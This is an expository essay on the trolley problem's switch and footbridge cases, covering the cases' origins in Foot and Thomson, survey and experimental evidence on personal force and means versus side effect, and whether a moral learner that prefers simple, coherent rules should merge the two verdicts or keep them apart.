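# The Switch and Footbridge Cases: Should a Moral Learner That Seeks Coherence Merge the Two Verdicts or Keep Them Apart?

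## The two cases and the three things a learner could do with them

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about when a person may cause one death to prevent several. Philosophers pose it through pairs of stories that most people judge differently, even though the numbers of dead and saved are the same. In the standard pair, a runaway trolley is heading toward five people. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it to a side track with one person, who will die. In the footbridge case, a bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path, which will stop the trolley but kill him. In surveys, most people approve of diverting the trolley and far fewer approve of pushing the man, a difference called the asymmetry.

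A system that learns morality from human judgments will have both verdicts in its training data. If it also favours simple and coherent rules, it may treat the difference between the verdicts as an error and remove it, or treat it as a moral distinction and learn it.

### Where the cases come from

Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, introduced the runaway vehicle to the modern debate. Foot imagines a tram driver who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on the first and one on the second. Foot compares the driver with a judge who can save five hostages from rioters only by framing an innocent person and having him executed. Foot thought that the driver should plainly steer towards the one man, and that most of us would be appalled at the framing. The article has no footbridge case. It does include a fat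 man, but he is stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a group of people who have dynamite while floodwater rises behind him.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced the footbridge case in a 1976 article that also gave the trolley problem its name. As Mahon (2021) recounts in *Murderer At The Switch*, Thomson kept Foot's driver, called him Edward, and added two agents. Frank is a passenger on a trolley whose driver has just died of shock, and he can turn it onto a side track. George stands on a footbridge next to a fat man, the only weight within reach heavy enough to stop the trolley. Replacing Edward with Frank changes what happens when the agent does nothing. If Edward fails to steer, he drives his trolley into five people and kills them, whereas if Frank does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody.

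In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) then made the agent a bystander instead of the driver. You are walking by the track when the driver sees five workmen ahead, finds that the brakes don't work, and faints. You can throw a switch to send the trolley down a spur, where it will kill one workman. In the footbridge case, the brakes have also failed and five workmen are on the track, but you are standing on a footbridge next to a very fat man who is leaning over the railing. A little shove would put him in the trolley's path.

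Thomson reported that everybody she had asked said that the driver may turn his trolley but that the man may not be pushed. For the bystander at the switch, she reported only her "own feeling" that a private person may intervene, and she granted that some people feel uncomfortable about it. She accepted that the bystander *may* turn the trolley, but did not accept the stronger claim that he *must*. The usual pair of verdicts is therefore that turning the trolley is permissible and pushing the man is not.

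### Why two verdicts are not yet a contradiction

Someone who accepts the switch and rejects the push has made two claims about two different acts. Logic finds nothing wrong with that, any more than with calling one mushroom edible and another poisonous. To turn the pair into a contradiction, a critic needs an argument with two premises:

1. Cases that are alike in every relevant respect must get the same verdict.
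2. The switch case and the footbridge case are alike in every relevant respect.

Let R(x) be the complete set of morally relevant facts about a case x, and let V(x) be the correct verdict on it. The first premise is that if R(a) = R(b), then V(a) = V(b). Equivalently, if the verdicts differ, the relevant facts must differ somewhere. So a person who keeps both verdicts needs to explain the difference. Someone who can't do so immediately still needs an explanation, but hasn't contradicted themselves. People often make distinctions correctly before they can explain them.

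Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a paper on the moral consistency of language models, finds a form of it in each of the large ethical traditions: universal rules in duty-based ethics, stable orderings of preference in ethics based on consequences, and integrity of character in virtue ethics. All of them assume that an agent's commitments do not vary arbitrarily across equivalent situations. The traditions disagree about the second premise, which concerns which situations are equivalent. If only the number of deaths matters, R contains nothing else, so the two cases are equivalent and the usual verdicts contradict each other. If it also matters how a death comes about, R contains more and the charge of contradiction fails. A critic who calls the usual verdicts inconsistent has therefore already taken a side in this disagreement.

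Philosophers have used the principle of treating like cases alike both to extend a verdict to a new case and to defend different verdicts on two cases. Thomson judged it permissible to deflect poisonous fumes from a hospital room with five patients towards a room with one, because the case seemed to be like the switch case "in all relevant respects". Foot had earlier used the principle to defend different verdicts on a tram driver and a judge. She argued that the driver must injure either five people or one, so his duties not to injure conflict and he should do the lesser injury. The judge can avoid injuring one person by failing to help five, and Foot held that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to help. She concluded that it is "not inconsistent of us" to treat the two cases differently.

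Foot's explanation does not work for the standard pair. A bystander who leaves the switch alone injures nobody, so the bystander's choice is like the judge's, not the driver's. The person deciding whether to push the man off the footbridge also has to choose between killing one and letting five die. Course notes from the University of Colorado, also titled *The Trolley Problem*, say that in both cases the agent seems to be *doing* harm to the one. Anyone who wants to keep the usual verdicts has to find a different distinction from Foot's.

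### Consistency, coherence and reflective equilibrium

Consistency means having no contradictions, which includes giving like cases like verdicts. Coherence is a stronger requirement. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls consistency "a weak requirement" and holds that beliefs cohere only if some of them also support or explain others. A long list of unconnected verdicts could be consistent and still not help a learner judge the next case.

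By this standard, "you may turn trolleys but not push people" is a poor principle, because it repeats the two verdicts without explaining them. Thomson made a serious attempt at a better one in 1985. She proposed that an agent may redirect a threat from five people to one, provided that the means of doing so do not themselves infringe that person's rights. Turning a trolley infringes nobody's rights, whereas shoving a man off a bridge would wrong him even if he landed unhurt. The principle also does not permit a surgeon to cut up a healthy visitor for organs that would save five patients. Mahon finds the proposal extremely weak, because the workman on the side track has a right not to be killed, and it can matter little to him that nobody shoved him. To keep the verdicts apart coherently, a learner would still need one principle of this kind, which yields both verdicts and gives acceptable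 answers in other cases.

Moral philosophers usually look for coherence by reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. Nelson Goodman described it for logic in 1955, and John Rawls named it in 1971 and made it central to ethics. One starts with considered judgments, those made by an informed and calm person with no stake in the answer, and looks for principles that would explain them. Where a principle clashes with any judgment, one may revise either. In the narrow form, one uses principles only to tidy up one's existing judgments. The wide form also takes into account rival moral theories and background knowledge, including psychological findings about where moral judgments come from.

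Rechnitzer (2022), in *Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium*, applies the method to these cases. The starting position has four verdicts: the judge must not frame, the driver must turn, the bystander may turn, and nobody may push. It also has two principles: a person must let five die if saving them requires killing one, and must not kill five if they can kill one instead. Only the bystander verdict conflicts with the principles. Dropping it would restore consistency, but Rechnitzer argues that the method does not allow this yet, because the verdict has some credibility of its own and the wish for consistency cannot outweigh that without further reasons. At that stage, it is still open whether the bystander's case resembles the driver's or the footbridge case in the respects that matter. Rechnitzer therefore requires a plausible argument for giving up any starting judgment. Without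 that condition, a person could write down a very simple system and reject every judgment that conflicts with it.

Coherence is a limited guide even for someone who follows the method carefully. Critics object that beliefs can fit together and still be what the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium* calls a "coherent fiction". The same person may also be able to reach more than one equilibrium. This could happen with the trolley cases, because a coherent position can permit both acts, forbid both, or permit one and forbid the other.

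### A learner that prefers simple rules

A learner might receive thousands of short descriptions of moral cases, each with the verdicts people gave, and have to find a rule that predicts the verdicts on cases it has not seen. Many rules will fit the data about equally well, so the learner needs a way to choose among them. A simplicity preference is a tendency to choose the rule with fewer parts or parameters. For example, "Act whenever more people will live" is simpler than "Act whenever more people will live, unless you would have to push someone to his death." A learner with this preference will add the extra clause only if it improves the predictions enough to justify the added length.

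We might hope that such a learner would end up wiser than its teachers, since some human mistakes are easy to recognise. If someone approves of an act when the question mentions the five who will be saved, but condemns the same act when it mentions the one who will die, at least one answer is wrong, because the facts are the same. A 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that wording and the order of the cases swayed professional philosophers too, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. A rule that ignores wording is shorter than one that depends on it, and here the shorter rule is also better. Slips that follow no pattern tend to drop out in the same way, as measurement errors do when a straight line is drawn through scattered points.

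Three papers support this hope. Bodlović and Kudlek (2024), in *Knowledge Versus Understanding*, say that one reason moral reasoning can lead to progress in people is that they can find and resolve inconsistencies. For language models, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a formal account of training for coherence, compares its end states to reflective equilibrium, and links it in theory and experiment to greater accuracy. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends wide reflective equilibrium for aligning these models because it can start from "culturally and historically skewed judgments" and refine them. The paper's example of a raw intuition, which the process starts from and may later reject, is that pushing a person off a bridge is wrong.

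The asymmetry is a harder case than a verdict that flips with the wording, because the switch and the footbridge differ in their facts and many people share the same pattern of approval. We can't tell from the verdicts alone whether that pattern reflects an insight or a mistake. In this respect the learner is close to narrow reflective equilibrium. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* describes this as a state in which general principles systematize a person's judgments "in parsimonious fashion". The learner may end up with an excellent compact description of what its teachers think, but finding out whether they are right requires the arguments and background knowledge that wide reflective equilibrium adds.

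### Permit both, forbid both, or keep the difference

Merging means giving both cases the same verdict, and there are two ways to do it.

**Permitting both** follows from the rule that one may cause one death to prevent five. The case for it would be strong if the feature that makes people object to pushing turned out to be morally unimportant, or if we had reason to distrust the process behind their reaction. The philosopher Peter Singer has made the second kind of argument, called a debunking argument, against the footbridge judgment. But the rule also allows the surgeon to cut up the visitor and the judge to frame an innocent man. A defender must accept those verdicts or add exceptions, and each exception takes away some of the simplicity that made the rule appealing.

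**Forbidding both** is easy to overlook, perhaps because most people find the switch case so simple. Its rule is just as short: do not kill one person to save five. The Colorado course notes include an absolutist version, on which killing is never permissible. Mahon defends the prohibition on Kantian grounds, and Thomson herself, late in life, came to forbid the switch. Mahon also attributes the view to Foot, which is a fair inference from her 1967 principles, although her article contains no bystander. Good reasons to think that killing is sufficiently worse than letting die would support this outcome, as would signs that approval of the switch is the less reliable of the two judgments. Its drawbacks are that it gives up the more popular verdict and that five people die whom a bystander could have saved.

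**Keeping the difference** requires a rule based on a feature that separates the two cases. Its supporters must also show that people's judgments follow this feature in many other cases, and that there is some reason to care about it apart from the verdicts it was meant to explain. If they cannot give that reason, the distinction may only restate the difference in verdicts at greater length.

An argument that the cases are alike supports merging without saying which verdict should go. A learner that removes the difference will nonetheless have to settle on one, and the make-up of its training data may decide the matter without anyone having argued for the result. To choose on better grounds, one has to take a series of decisions, roughly in this order:

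1. Is the asymmetry large and stable enough to need explaining, or does it disappear when the wording or the order of the cases changes?
2. Which feature does it follow? The two cases differ in several ways at once, so this takes further cases that vary one feature at a time.
3. Does that feature matter morally? Two candidates have dominated the debate: the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, and the distinction between harm that a plan needs in order to work and harm that is only a foreseen side effect.
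4. Do the processes behind the two judgments give a reason to trust one of them less?
5. What would a simplicity preference do with the two verdicts, given realistic data, and does that agree with the answers so far?
6. How much should it count that people, or trained models, in fact revise one verdict when they come under pressure to be consistent?
7. Is the evidence good enough to merge the verdicts in one direction or to keep them apart, or should the learner leave the question open for now?

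## Measuring the difference and finding the feature it follows

The gap between the verdicts on the switch and footbridge cases is much larger than a few percentage points, though its size varies a good deal from survey to survey. A learner would have little reason to distinguish the cases if the gap were only a few points or appeared in only some surveys.

### How large the difference is

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, put both cases to visitors to a website called the Moral Sense Test. They counted only the first case each visitor judged, so that one case could not influence the answer to the other. Of 2,646 people, 89% of those who read the switch case said that Denise, a passenger on the train, may turn it, and 11% of those who read the footbridge case said that a man named Frank may shove the other man. People who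 had studied moral philosophy answered almost exactly like people who had not. The gap appeared in all 36 demographic groups large enough to test, but most of the visitors were American and all of them read English.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) tested a far larger and more international sample in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. They added the trolley cases to the Moral Machine, a popular website about the ethics of self-driving cars, and about 70,000 people responded. Averaged across countries, 81% chose to act in the switch case, 72% in a third case called the loop, and 51% in the footbridge case. In the loop, the side track curves back towards the five, and the trolley fails to reach them only because it hits the one person and stops. In all 42 countries, support for acting was highest in the switch case, lower in the loop and lowest in the footbridge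 case.

Both surveys found a difference in the same direction, but it was 78 points in the older survey and 30 in the newer one. Most of the change is in the footbridge case, where approval rose from 11% to 51%. Several things could explain this. Hauser and colleagues asked whether the act was permissible, whereas Awad and colleagues showed people pictures of the two outcomes and asked what the man in blue should do. The Moral Machine's visitors were also unusual. Of the roughly 20,000 who filled in a questionnaire about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that approval of pushing has risen over recent decades, reaching 45 to 60% among people born after 1990. The older survey shows a hint of this too, since 21% of visitors under 20 approved of pushing but only 6% of those in their fifties did.

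Countries also differ, more over pushing than over the small step from switch to loop. Awad and colleagues found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person, in all three cases, in countries with higher relational mobility, where it is easier to find new friends and partners. Across 23 countries the correlation was 0.67 for the switch and 0.64 for the footbridge. They suggest that endorsing a sacrifice makes a person look less trustworthy, which does more harm where friends are hard to replace. If so, social pressure explains part of the level of approval, but not why the three cases keep their order. *Small-scale utilitarianism* (2021) reports high acceptance of such sacrifices among a horticultural population in Nicaragua, so small or traditional societies do not all show low approval.

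A learner can therefore rely more on how the cases rank by approval than on any particular approval rate. It would learn from the 2007 data that almost everyone rejects the push, but from the 2020 data that people are evenly split.

### Several features change at once

The switch and footbridge cases differ in at least four ways that might matter:

- **Means or side effect.** The plan in the footbridge case needs the man's body to stop the trolley. In the switch case, the plan would work just as well if the side track were empty.
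- **Personal force.** This is force that the agent's own muscles apply directly to the victim. Pushing a man with a pole involves it. Shooting him does not, because the force of an explosion drives the bullet.
- **Contact.** The agent touches the man on the footbridge and does not touch the worker on the side track.
- **New or redirected threat.** Turning the trolley moves an existing danger from five people to one. Pushing the man exposes him to a danger he was not in before.

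Suppose that approval falls by *m* points if the death is a means, by *f* if there is personal force, by *c* if there is contact and by *n* if the threat is new. The switch case has none of these features and the footbridge case has all four, so the gap in approval is

*m + f + c + n* + (any further effect of the features in combination).

Hauser and colleagues put the total drop at 78 points. All 78 could come from personal force, or all from the use of a death as a means. The entire drop could also come from two features together, with no feature mattering alone. More answers to the same two cases would measure the total more precisely but wouldn't show how to divide it among the features.

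Researchers have therefore designed variants that have only some of the features. Most of the variants in the table come from *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009).

| Variant | What the agent does | Role of the death | Personal force | Contact | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Turns the trolley onto a side track with one person | Side effect | No | No | Redirected |
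| Loop | Turns it onto a track that leads back to the five, where one person's body stops it | Means | No | No | Redirected |
| Loop with weight | Does the same, but a heavy weight behind the person stops it | Side effect | No | No | Redirected |
| Trapdoor | Uses a switch to drop a man from the footbridge into its path | Means | No | No | New |
| Pole | Pushes the man off with a pole | Means | Yes | No | New |
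| Footbridge | Pushes the man off by hand | Means | Yes | Yes | New |
| Collision | Runs across a narrow footbridge to reach the switch, knocking a man off on the way | Side effect | Yes | Yes | New |
| Clearing the way | Pushes the man off the narrow footbridge to get to the switch | Disputed: the plan needs the push but not the death | Yes | Yes | New |

Two rows that differ in only one column make a clean comparison. The pole and the footbridge differ only in contact, the trapdoor and the pole only in personal force, and the loop and the trapdoor only in whether the threat is new. Two pairs differ only in the role of the death: the loop with and without the weight, where nobody uses force, and the footbridge and the collision, where somebody does. Philosophers also use the loop as an objection to the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm intended as a means is harder to justify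 than harm foreseen as a side effect.

### Experiments that separate the features

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, wrote 18 pairs of stories, with the two stories in each pair differing in one respect. Six pairs contrasted harm by action with harm by omission, six contrasted harm as a means with harm as a side effect, and six contrasted harm with and without contact. The 332 participants rated each act from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). In 17 of the 18 pairs, the average ratings differed significantly in the expected direction.

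Three of the stories lead step by step from something like the switch case to the footbridge case. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts a boxcar and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of a boxcar so that his body will slow it down. Frank pushes the man by hand. Ratings fell by 0.50 points (*d* = 0.29) from Dennis to Evan, where the death becomes a means, and by another 1.07 points (*d* = 0.62) from Evan to Frank, where a push replaces the lever. Cohen's *d* expresses a difference in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In this sequence, about a third of the decline comes with the change to a means and two thirds with the push. The split might be different if the push were introduced first, but this set can't test that because it has no story in which the agent pushes someone as a side effect.

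Participants also had to explain their judgments, and most could not name the difference between means and side effect when their ratings followed it. They gave an adequate explanation for 81% of the action and omission pairs they justified, 60% of the contact pairs and only 32% of the means and side-effect pairs. For the contact pairs, many could state the difference but were reluctant to say that it mattered morally. Hauser and colleagues likewise found that, of 330 people who accepted the switch, rejected the shove and gave a usable explanation, 70% failed to identify any factual difference that could account for their answers. A learner trained on people's stated reasons would therefore get a poor picture of the rule behind their verdicts.

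Cushman and colleagues had compared pushing by hand with pulling a lever, which changes contact and personal force together. Greene and colleagues separated the two. They recruited people in public places in New York and Boston, gave each person one version of the footbridge case, and had them rate the act on a nine-point scale. Participants rated pushing with a pole about the same as pushing by hand, so contact made no detectable difference. Whether the person working the trapdoor stood next to the victim or far away also made no detectable difference. But the 72 people who judged the pole rated the act significantly lower than the 160 who judged the trapdoor (*d* = 0.40).

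A second experiment, with 91 people, set the problem on an overloaded speedboat. Five swimmers will drown unless the boat loses a passenger who cannot swim. The average rating out of 7 was 2.28 for removing the passenger by hand, 2.33 for removing him with an oar, and 3.3 for accelerating so that he tumbles off the back. Personal force again lowered the rating (*d* = 0.69 for the oar against acceleration).

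In all these stories the death was a means, so they could not show whether force also matters when the death is a side effect. To test this, Greene and colleagues gave 366 people one of four cases: the loop, the loop with a weight, the collision, or clearing the way. People rated pushing the man aside to clear the way significantly less acceptable than each of the other three acts, which did not differ significantly from one another. Knocking a man to his death by running into him was about as acceptable as turning a trolley onto him, even though the collision involved contact, force and a new threat.

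Greene and colleagues then sorted the 19 stories about actions from the 2006 study in the same way. The average ratings, on the scale from 1 to 7, were:

| | Death as side effect | Death as means |
|---|---|---|
| No personal force | 4.25 | 3.58 |
| Personal force | 4.53 | 2.92 |

Making the death a means lowered the rating by 0.67 points without personal force and by 1.61 points with it. Adding force lowered the rating when the death was a means but not when it was a side effect. The two features therefore interact, meaning that their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. A rule that describes these judgments must include the combination of the two features, because people object most strongly when an agent uses muscular force on someone and the plan depends on doing so.

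The evidence on means without force is less settled. It made a difference in the reanalysis, but people in the four-case experiment rated the two loops alike. Hauser and colleagues had earlier found that 72% approved of the loop with a weight and 56% approved of the loop without one. Greene and colleagues attribute that gap to the wording, since only the text for the loop without a weight called the victim a "heavy object". The criticism is fair, but their own comparison had 152 people in one group and 74 in the other, and an experiment of that size would miss a small effect (*d* = 0.2) more often than not. Approval also fell nine points from switch to loop in the 42-country survey, which did not use the phrase. This too suggests a small effect, although those two cases also differ in the layout of the track. Means without force probably lowers approval a little, by an amount that depends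 on the story.

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated these experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries, each of whom judged one trolley case and one speedboat case. The main analysis excluded 80.6% of the participants because they already knew such dilemmas (as more than half of the sample did), failed attention checks or had other problems. Among those who remained, personal force lowered approval in the trolley cases in all three groups of countries (*d* = 0.29 in the Western group, 0.38 in the Eastern and 0.51 in the Southern). The speedboat cases had the same result, as did an analysis that kept the people who knew the dilemmas.

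The evidence for the interaction was less consistent across regions. Bago and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it does not, and required at least 10 for strong evidence. For the trolley cases, the figure was about 150 billion in the Western group, 9.4 in the Southern and 0.6 in the Eastern. Including people who already knew the dilemmas raised the Southern figure to about three million, but the Eastern one to only 2.9. The aversion to personal force therefore looks general. Its dependence on the death being a means is well established in Western countries, fairly likely in the Southern group and unresolved in the Eastern one.

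*The means/side-effect distinction in moral cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) combined 101 published and unpublished results from 24,058 participants. On average, people judged harm as a side effect more leniently than harm as a means, by 0.87 standard deviations when different people judged the two cases and 0.57 when the same people judged both. Feltz and May describe the overall difference as small, although 0.87 is large by the usual convention. They found that its size depended mainly on whether the agent caused the harm by personal contact, which usually also involves personal force. The average therefore does not isolate the effect of means, because in many of the comparisons the means case also has a push.

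In 2017 the philosopher Peter Railton tested cases in which people's verdicts didn't fit a rule about force. In Bus, pushing a large man onto a suicide bomber keeps the bomb from killing five passengers, and people tended to approve. In Beckon, the agent only beckons to a large man, who steps in front of the trolley and stops it with his body, and people tended to disapprove. When Railton asked how they would regard a roommate who had done such things, 79% said they would trust him less if he had beckoned, and 78% if he had pushed the man off the footbridge. This suggests that people may be judging what sort of person would do such a thing. In *To beckon or not to beckon*, McHugh, Francis and colleagues (2024) found in a pilot study that a confound had probably affected Railton's results. With better materials and larger samples, they found that personal force and the role of the death both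 influenced judgments.

The newness of the threat has been tested less directly. *Age-Related Differences in Contribution of Rule-Based Thinking toward Moral Evaluations* (2017) argues that the most relevant variable may be whether the agent deflects an existing threat. The collision case is evidence against this as a complete explanation, because it creates a new threat and people rated it no lower than the loop. Newness might still matter when the death is a means. Greene and colleagues noticed that the trapdoor was rated about the same as pushing the man out of the way, roughly 5 out of 9, and people had rated that push below the loop. If the two experiments are comparable, people find the trapdoor less acceptable than the loop, even though neither involves contact or force. Greene and colleagues speculate that dropping a man onto the tracks counts as an additional intentional harm.

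A learner that used a single feature to predict human verdicts would thus get some cases wrong. The rule "Do not push people" doesn't account for people's disapproval of the trapdoor case, and it wrongly forbids the collision. "Do not use a death as a means" predicts too large a gap between switch and loop and too small a gap between trapdoor and footbridge. The combination of means and personal force fits better than either alone, though means still has a smaller effect on its own.

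### Permissible but not required

These experiments try to explain why people reject the push. Their approval of the switch may also need explaining, because a rule that only counts lives implies more than that you may turn the trolley to save five people at the expense of one. It implies that you must turn it, and that turning a trolley away from one person and onto another makes no moral difference.

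In *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, Sheskin and Baumard (2016) tested both predictions in small online experiments, each with 100 Americans divided between two questions. Of those asked whether it was morally *acceptable* for John to switch the trolley from five people to one, 70% said yes. Of those asked whether it was morally *required*, 36% said yes. When the side track was empty, 92% said that John must switch the trolley, so a general reluctance to call anything required does not explain the 36%. With one person on each track, only 28% in one experiment and 22% in another found switching acceptable. With a painting on each track instead, 60% found it acceptable.

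Most people therefore consider more than the number of lives saved in the switch case. They seem to start from an objection to causing a death, which saving more people can outweigh without creating a duty to act. This is close to Thomson's 1985 view that the bystander may turn the trolley but need not. The two verdicts are then closer than they look, since the same objection could apply in both cases but be stronger against the push.

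The averages hide a three-way disagreement, however. If everyone who thinks switching is required would also call it acceptable, the figures imply that about 36% think John must switch, 34% think he may but need not, and 30% think he must not. These shares are rough, since about 50 people answered each question. Still, they suggest that "permissible but not required" is only one of three common views, and that more people would forbid the switch than the label "the usual verdict" suggests.

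### What can go wrong in the measurement

People may reject the push because they doubt that the man's body would stop the trolley, even if the story stipulates that it will. If the push works with probability *p*, the expected number of deaths is 1 + 5(1 − *p*), because the man dies in any case and the five die if he fails to stop the trolley. Five people die if nobody pushes, so pushing has the lower expected toll only if *p* is above 0.2. Someone who cared only about the number of deaths could approve of the switch and reject the push without drawing any moral distinction, but only if they gave the push less than a one-in-five chance of working.

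Hauser and colleagues found that some readers have such doubts. They set aside 267 of 597 explanations because people had left them blank or added assumptions, for instance that a man's body cannot stop a train. Greene and colleagues measured these doubts by asking participants, after their verdict, how likely the act was to turn out as described, better or worse. People who expected a worse outcome gave lower ratings. The effect of personal force remained after they adjusted for these expectations, so doubt alone does not explain it. The adjustment is imperfect, though, because someone who already disapproves of the push may invent the doubt to justify the verdict.

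Judgments of such strange events may also not carry over to ordinary ones. Earlier researchers had found that judgments of a standard trolley story depend on the agent's role. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, tested the same structure in a more familiar setting, and the effect reversed. They did not test the contrast between switch and footbridge, but a learner should still be careful about extending any pattern from runaway trolleys to hospitals or traffic.

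Question wording can change people's answers substantially. In Sheskin and Baumard's experiment, replacing "acceptable" with "required" halved the share of people who said yes. Other researchers have asked whether the act is "permissible" or "appropriate", or what the agent "should" do. "Should" is especially ambiguous, since one person may take it to mean "must" and another "had better". People answer "Would you push him?" by predicting their own behaviour, and someone may think the push permissible but know that they could never do it. *Simulating Moral Actions* (2017) studies personal force by having participants act out a choice in virtual reality, and such results should not be pooled with verdicts on somebody else's conduct. The length and style of a story can also matter, which is one reason Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment reloaded*, rewrote 46 moral dilemmas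 in a more uniform format.

Small samples also contain errors. Sheskin and Baumard included a reversed case in which John could turn the trolley away from one person and onto five, and 18% called this acceptable. Some of these participants may have had reasons, but most were more likely inattentive or misread the case. Sheskin and Baumard excluded nobody from their analyses, whereas Hauser and colleagues dropped anyone who approved of a death when there was a harmless alternative.

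A single approval rate can also combine several attitudes. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (2020) points out that approval may fall because people feel more strongly against doing the harm, less strongly in favour of saving the larger number, or both. People may also dislike intervening at all. Refusing to push and refusing to switch both mean doing nothing, so a person who always prefers inaction gives the same answers as one who objects to killing. Researchers who use the CNI model, the subject of *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), try to separate these influences by estimating people's sensitivity to consequences, their sensitivity to moral norms and their general preference for inaction.

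Averages don't show how many individuals hold both of the usual verdicts. In the loop experiments, approval differed by 16 points when different people judged the two loops, but only 5.8% of those who saw both in one session judged them differently. Hauser and colleagues also contacted people about 20 weeks after they had judged one loop and gave them the other. Of the 207 who replied, 33% accepted the version with the weight and rejected the one without it. The researchers had selected people whose first answer made this pattern possible, so the 33% is not an estimate for the whole population. The single-session figure may be low partly because of order effects, in which judging one case changes the verdict on the next.

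The approval rates at least limit how many people could approve of switching but not pushing. If 89% approve of switching and 11% approve of pushing, that share must be between 78% and 89%, provided that the two groups of respondents were alike. In the 42-country survey, where the rates were 81% and 51%, the share is between 30% and 49%. At least 32% approved of both acts, and at most 19% rejected both. A learner that concluded from these averages that everyone approves of switching but not pushing would be wrong about more than half of the people in the average country.

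## Judging the distinction between doing and allowing harm

The distinction between doing harm and allowing it can't by itself separate the switch case from the footbridge case, because in both cases the agent kills one person instead of letting five die.

It can still affect both verdicts. Suppose a learner gives each act a score and permits the act if the score is above zero. Let *B* be the value of having one person die instead of five, *K* the weight against killing, and *P* whatever else counts against pushing. The switch scores *B − K* and the footbridge *B − K − P*. The gap between them is *P*, however large *K* is, but *K* helps to decide which verdicts result:

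- If *K + P* is less than *B*, the learner permits both acts.
- If *B* lies between *K* and *K + P*, it permits the switch and forbids the push.
- If *K* is greater than *B*, it forbids both.

Anyone who thinks killing is much worse than letting die thus has a reason to forbid both acts, unless turning a trolley is somehow special. Philosophers have tried to explain what might make it so.

### What Foot's duties separate

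Foot's explanation uses negative duties, which are duties to refrain from things like killing and robbing, and positive duties, which are duties to help. She stretches the term "positive duties" to cover acts of charity. She holds that negative duties are generally stricter. For example, a parent may not commit murder to get food for starving children, even though hardly any duty to help is stronger than a parent's.

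The theory handles several medical cases well. If one patient needs a whole supply of a drug and five others need a fifth of it each, the doctors have only duties to help, and Foot thinks they should save the five. If making a gas would save five patients but its fumes would kill a sixth, the doctors would be injuring one person to help others, and she thinks they may not make it. The theory also distinguishes her tram driver, who will kill either one person or five, from a surgeon who can save five patients only by killing a healthy visitor.

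According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Foot later defined the distinction by the agent's relation to a harmful sequence of events. An agent does harm by starting the sequence or keeping it going, and allows harm by failing to stop it or by removing an obstacle to it. This differs from the distinction between moving and keeping still, since an actor who stays at home spoils the play rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled. By this test, throwing the switch and pushing the man both start a sequence that kills someone who was safe.

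Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, adds a case that Foot did not consider. A driver is heading for five people and cannot steer away, but can press a button that topples a fat man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Including Kamm's case, Foot's duties have these implications:

| Agent | By acting | By not acting | Foot's duties imply | Usual judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who can steer | Kills one | Kills five | Should steer | May steer |
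| Surgeon | Kills one | Lets five die | May not operate | May not operate |
| Bystander at the switch | Kills one | Lets five die | May not turn the trolley | May turn it |
| Person on the footbridge | Kills one | Lets five die | May not push | May not push |
| Driver who can only topple a man | Kills one | Kills five | Should topple him | May not, according to Kamm |

The theory thus seems too strict about the bystander and too lenient about Kamm's driver. Foot left some room to address the first problem, saying she had not shown that injuring one person to help others is always wrong, whatever the balance of good and evil. But if five lives are enough to justify turning the trolley, the theory needs a further reason why they are not enough to justify operating or pushing.

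The last row rests mainly on Kamm's own intuition. When Greene and colleagues asked people about a bystander who drops a man through a trapdoor, the average rating was near the middle of the scale, so many people might let the driver press the button. Thomson had found a related limit in a clearer case, in which a surgeon has poisoned five patients and now repents. If he does nothing, he will have killed five people, but he still may not cut up a healthy visitor for the organs that would save them. So the principle that it is better to kill one than five can't apply to everyone who will otherwise have killed five. Thomson suggests restricting it to choices between two killings that the agent could carry out here and now. That excludes the surgeon, who has already poisoned his patients, but Kamm's driver still seems to face such a choice.

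### Redirecting a threat without infringing a right

Thomson concluded in 1985 that "kill" and "let die" were too blunt for the problem, and that we should look at how the agent kills and saves. What she called a distributive exemption is an exception to the usual ban on killing one person to save five. It allows the agent to redirect a threat on two conditions: the very thing that threatens the five must come to threaten the one instead, and the agent's means must not infringe any of that person's stringent rights.

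Thomson illustrates the first condition with a ceiling that is about to fall on five hospital patients. We can hold it up with a pump, but the pump will release lethal fumes into a sixth patient's room. Thomson thinks we may not use it, because the ceiling threatens the five but the fumes would kill the sixth. She thinks deflecting fumes that already threaten the five is different.

The bystander at the switch meets both conditions. Thomson holds that pushing the man off the footbridge meets the first condition, even though he was in no danger before. The trolley that would have hit the five hits him instead, so the push also redirects the threat. It fails only the second condition, because toppling a person off a footbridge infringes his rights. Thomson therefore distinguishes the switch from the surgeon's case by redirection, and from the footbridge case by the man's right not to be toppled.

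Thomson has to defend this second condition against an obvious workaround. Suppose the man is leaning on a low handrail and you can make him fall by wobbling it. Nobody has a right against your wobbling a handrail. She replies that your means include everything you must succeed in doing for the trolley to threaten him, and that includes toppling him.

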